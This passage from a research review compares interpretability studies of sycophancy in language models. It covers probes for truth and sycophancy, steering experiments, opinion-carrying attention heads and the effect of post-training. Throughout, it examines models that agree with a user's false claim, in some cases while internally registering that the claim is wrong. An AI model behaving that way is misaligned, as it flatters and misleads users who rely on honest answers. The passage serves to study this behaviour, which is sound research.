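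$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions of the two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how the dimensions vary separately and together. Suppose there are two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, but their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98, because both probes have the same weight on the dimension with much more variance.

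The Mahalanobis cosine predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on another ($R^2$ = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). This close fit partly follows from the formula, which gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores closely match those of a nearly perfect probe must also do well. The measure is useful for comparing probes, but it does not explain why sycophancy is different. It does rule out the explanation that truth and sycophancy look unrelated only because of dimensions that hardly vary, since their similarity was still low after correcting for those dimensions.

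### General and specific directions

A probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on every one, including the sycophancy dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one dataset at a time fails to find it.

A single direction that separates both true from false claims and honest from sycophantic replies is only limited evidence that the two distinctions share a mechanism. The claims might differ along one dimension and the replies along an unrelated one. The direction (1, 1) would then separate both, even though the network never combines the two dimensions. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

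They also looked for directions that differ in how many datasets they work on. After training a probe on all the datasets, they removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first of these general directions had an accuracy of at least 0.85 on every dataset. After they removed the general directions, probes trained on a single dataset still worked on that dataset but did little better than guessing on most of the others. Further tests that erased one type of truth at a time suggested that most directions apply to three to six datasets. The "spectrum" in the title refers to this range of general, intermediate and narrow directions in the same network.

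To find out whether the network uses these directions, they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Narrow directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, making the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the right answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. The sycophancy direction lowered the ratio more than the general direction did.

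The effects are small. The questions were plain factual ones that did not include any user's opinion, so there was little reason to expect a sycophancy direction, or a general direction partly about sycophancy, to improve the answers. Steering the model while a user insisted on a wrong answer would be a fairer test. Still, these results do not support the idea that one general direction makes a model's statements match what it holds true.

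Post-training seems to have made sycophancy less similar to other kinds of falsehood inside the models. In base versions of Llama, probes trained on factual statements detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, it was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Qwen models showed the same change only when the researchers penalized complicated probes more strongly, so the size of the effect depends on the method.

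*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* suggests a reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten early attention heads that carried the user's opinion most strongly had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the chat model. The effect of the late heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed (0.117 and 0.118). If the user's opinion has more influence over what a chat model retrieves, the model may more often represent the user's answer as true, in which case a truth probe would have no falsehood to detect.

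### Can both studies be right?

Pandey argues that the results conflict because the studies used different kinds of probe. A logistic regression trained on the full residual stream will use anything that helps with its own task, including features that don't help with another. Pandey holds that the average difference between two sets of activations captures only what the tasks share. This would explain why Ying and colleagues, who used full probes, found little transfer, while Pandey's simpler directions transferred with an AUROC of 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B.

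The details of the two studies do not support the plausible explanation that some probes learn too much about their own task. The probe that scored 0.83 was a logistic regression on the full residual stream, according to an appendix to Pandey's paper, and this is the kind of probe that should have failed if that explanation were right. Ying and colleagues also tested probes from earlier research, including one that used average differences, and these missed sycophancy too. An average difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, so it does not isolate what the tasks share.

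The examples differ more than the probes do. Genadi and colleagues, whose directions for truthfulness and sycophancy were also dissimilar, used a third kind of comparison:

| Study | Examples compared | Link between sycophancy and truth |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* | The user is wrong, or the user is right, whatever the model goes on to reply | Median of 67% of top heads shared; AUROC of 0.83–0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth |
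| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | The model gives up its own answer for the user's, or the user prefers the model's own answer | AUROC of about 0.55 |
| Genadi and colleagues | The model gives up a correct answer under pressure, or keeps it | 32% of top heads shared; average cosine of −0.22 |

Gemma-2-2B resisted sycophancy on 72% of Pandey's prompts with a mistaken user, so an average over all of them could show a strong error signal that came mainly from cases where the model went on to correct the user. Ying and colleagues included only cases where the model gave in. Both results would make sense if the network usually registers a user's mistake in the same way as any other false statement, and tends to give in when it fails to register it. The missed-error account would then be right about the cases where the model gives in, and the title of Pandey's paper would be wrong about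 them.

One of Pandey's own analyses suggests that the model missed the error in the runs where it agreed. Pandey used the logit lens to measure, at each layer, the difference between runs where the model resisted and runs where it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 by the end. Pandey interprets this as the network reaching the correct answer and then overriding it. But if the agreeing runs had reached the correct answer first, they should have resembled the resisting runs until the override. The large difference at layer 19 suggests that the two kinds of run had already separated by then. This evidence is only moderate, because scores from different layers are not strictly comparable.

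Qwen3-8B is evidence on the other side. It agreed with every mistaken user, so its average cannot come from cases where it resisted. A probe trained on its sycophancy prompts still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.85, so the model evidently contained information about which claims were wrong but agreed with them anyway. However, Qwen3-8B also did no better than chance when it judged statements that no user had endorsed. It may have answered "yes" or "true" to nearly everything, in which case its agreement had little to do with pleasing the user.

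Sorting Pandey's prompts by whether the model agrees with the user's error or objects to it would help show whether the model registers the errors it agrees with. If the shared heads respond as strongly before it agrees as before it objects, the model registers the error and agrees anyway. If they respond more weakly before it agrees, the model has at least partly missed the error.

### A separate signal for the user's opinion

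If the shared heads help a model to resist, something else must push it towards the user's answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* makes a similar criticism of Pandey's method, arguing that heads chosen by comparing wrong opinions with right ones probably reflect truthfulness rather than the opinion itself. That study instead identifies its early opinion heads by comparing the same question with and without an opinion.

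In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, restoring the activity of four opinion heads to its level when the prompt contained no opinion reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. The starting rate was 100% because the test used only questions on which the model had given in to the opinion. Switching off a single head increased the share of correct answers by up to 44 percentage points when the prompt contained a wrong opinion, and reduced accuracy on plain questions by at most 6 points.

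These heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer rather than the answer itself. The researchers copied the output of individual heads from one question into an unrelated one. Copying an answer-retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely in the second. Copying an opinion head had only about a fifth of that effect, presumably because the new prompt contained nothing for the pointer to refer to. Such a pointer can identify what the user said without any judgement about whether the user is right.

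Sycophancy may therefore depend on the balance between two signals, one for what the user thinks and one for whether the claim is wrong. Lying on instruction could use the second signal without the first, since no user's opinion is involved. The balance between the signals would explain why silencing one set of heads makes a model more sycophantic while silencing another makes it less so. Nobody has yet shown both effects in the same model. Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model to test, since Pandey and the opinion-head study both examined it.

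### Guessing and indifference

Neither Pandey nor Ying and colleagues studied confabulation separately. Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered confidently or correctly, which excludes most cases where it had no answer stored. Pandey's results probably include some cases of ignorance, which the study does not separate from the rest. Gemma-2-2B judged only 69% of statements correctly, so it may sometimes have agreed with a mistaken user because it did not know the answer.

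The two studies also don't test directly for indifference to truth, because neither changed a model's stored answer to see whether its reply would change. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma comes closest. It suggests that the model was not indifferent overall, because a model that copied users regardless of the truth would have agreed with them just as often before the heads were silenced. But the result is an average over many questions, so the model could still have been indifferent on some of them.

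The two studies therefore concern a possible link between lying and sycophancy, and neither tests for a mechanism common to lying, guessing and indifferent talk. Gemma-2-2B would be convenient for this test, because Ferrando and colleagues have already found the direction that makes its chat version decline questions about unfamiliar names. An experimenter could switch off Pandey's 13 heads and ask the model about invented people. If the heads belong to a general honesty mechanism, the model should start inventing answers as well as agreeing with mistaken users. If it still declined as often as before, declining to answer and disagreeing with a mistaken user would depend on different parts of the network.
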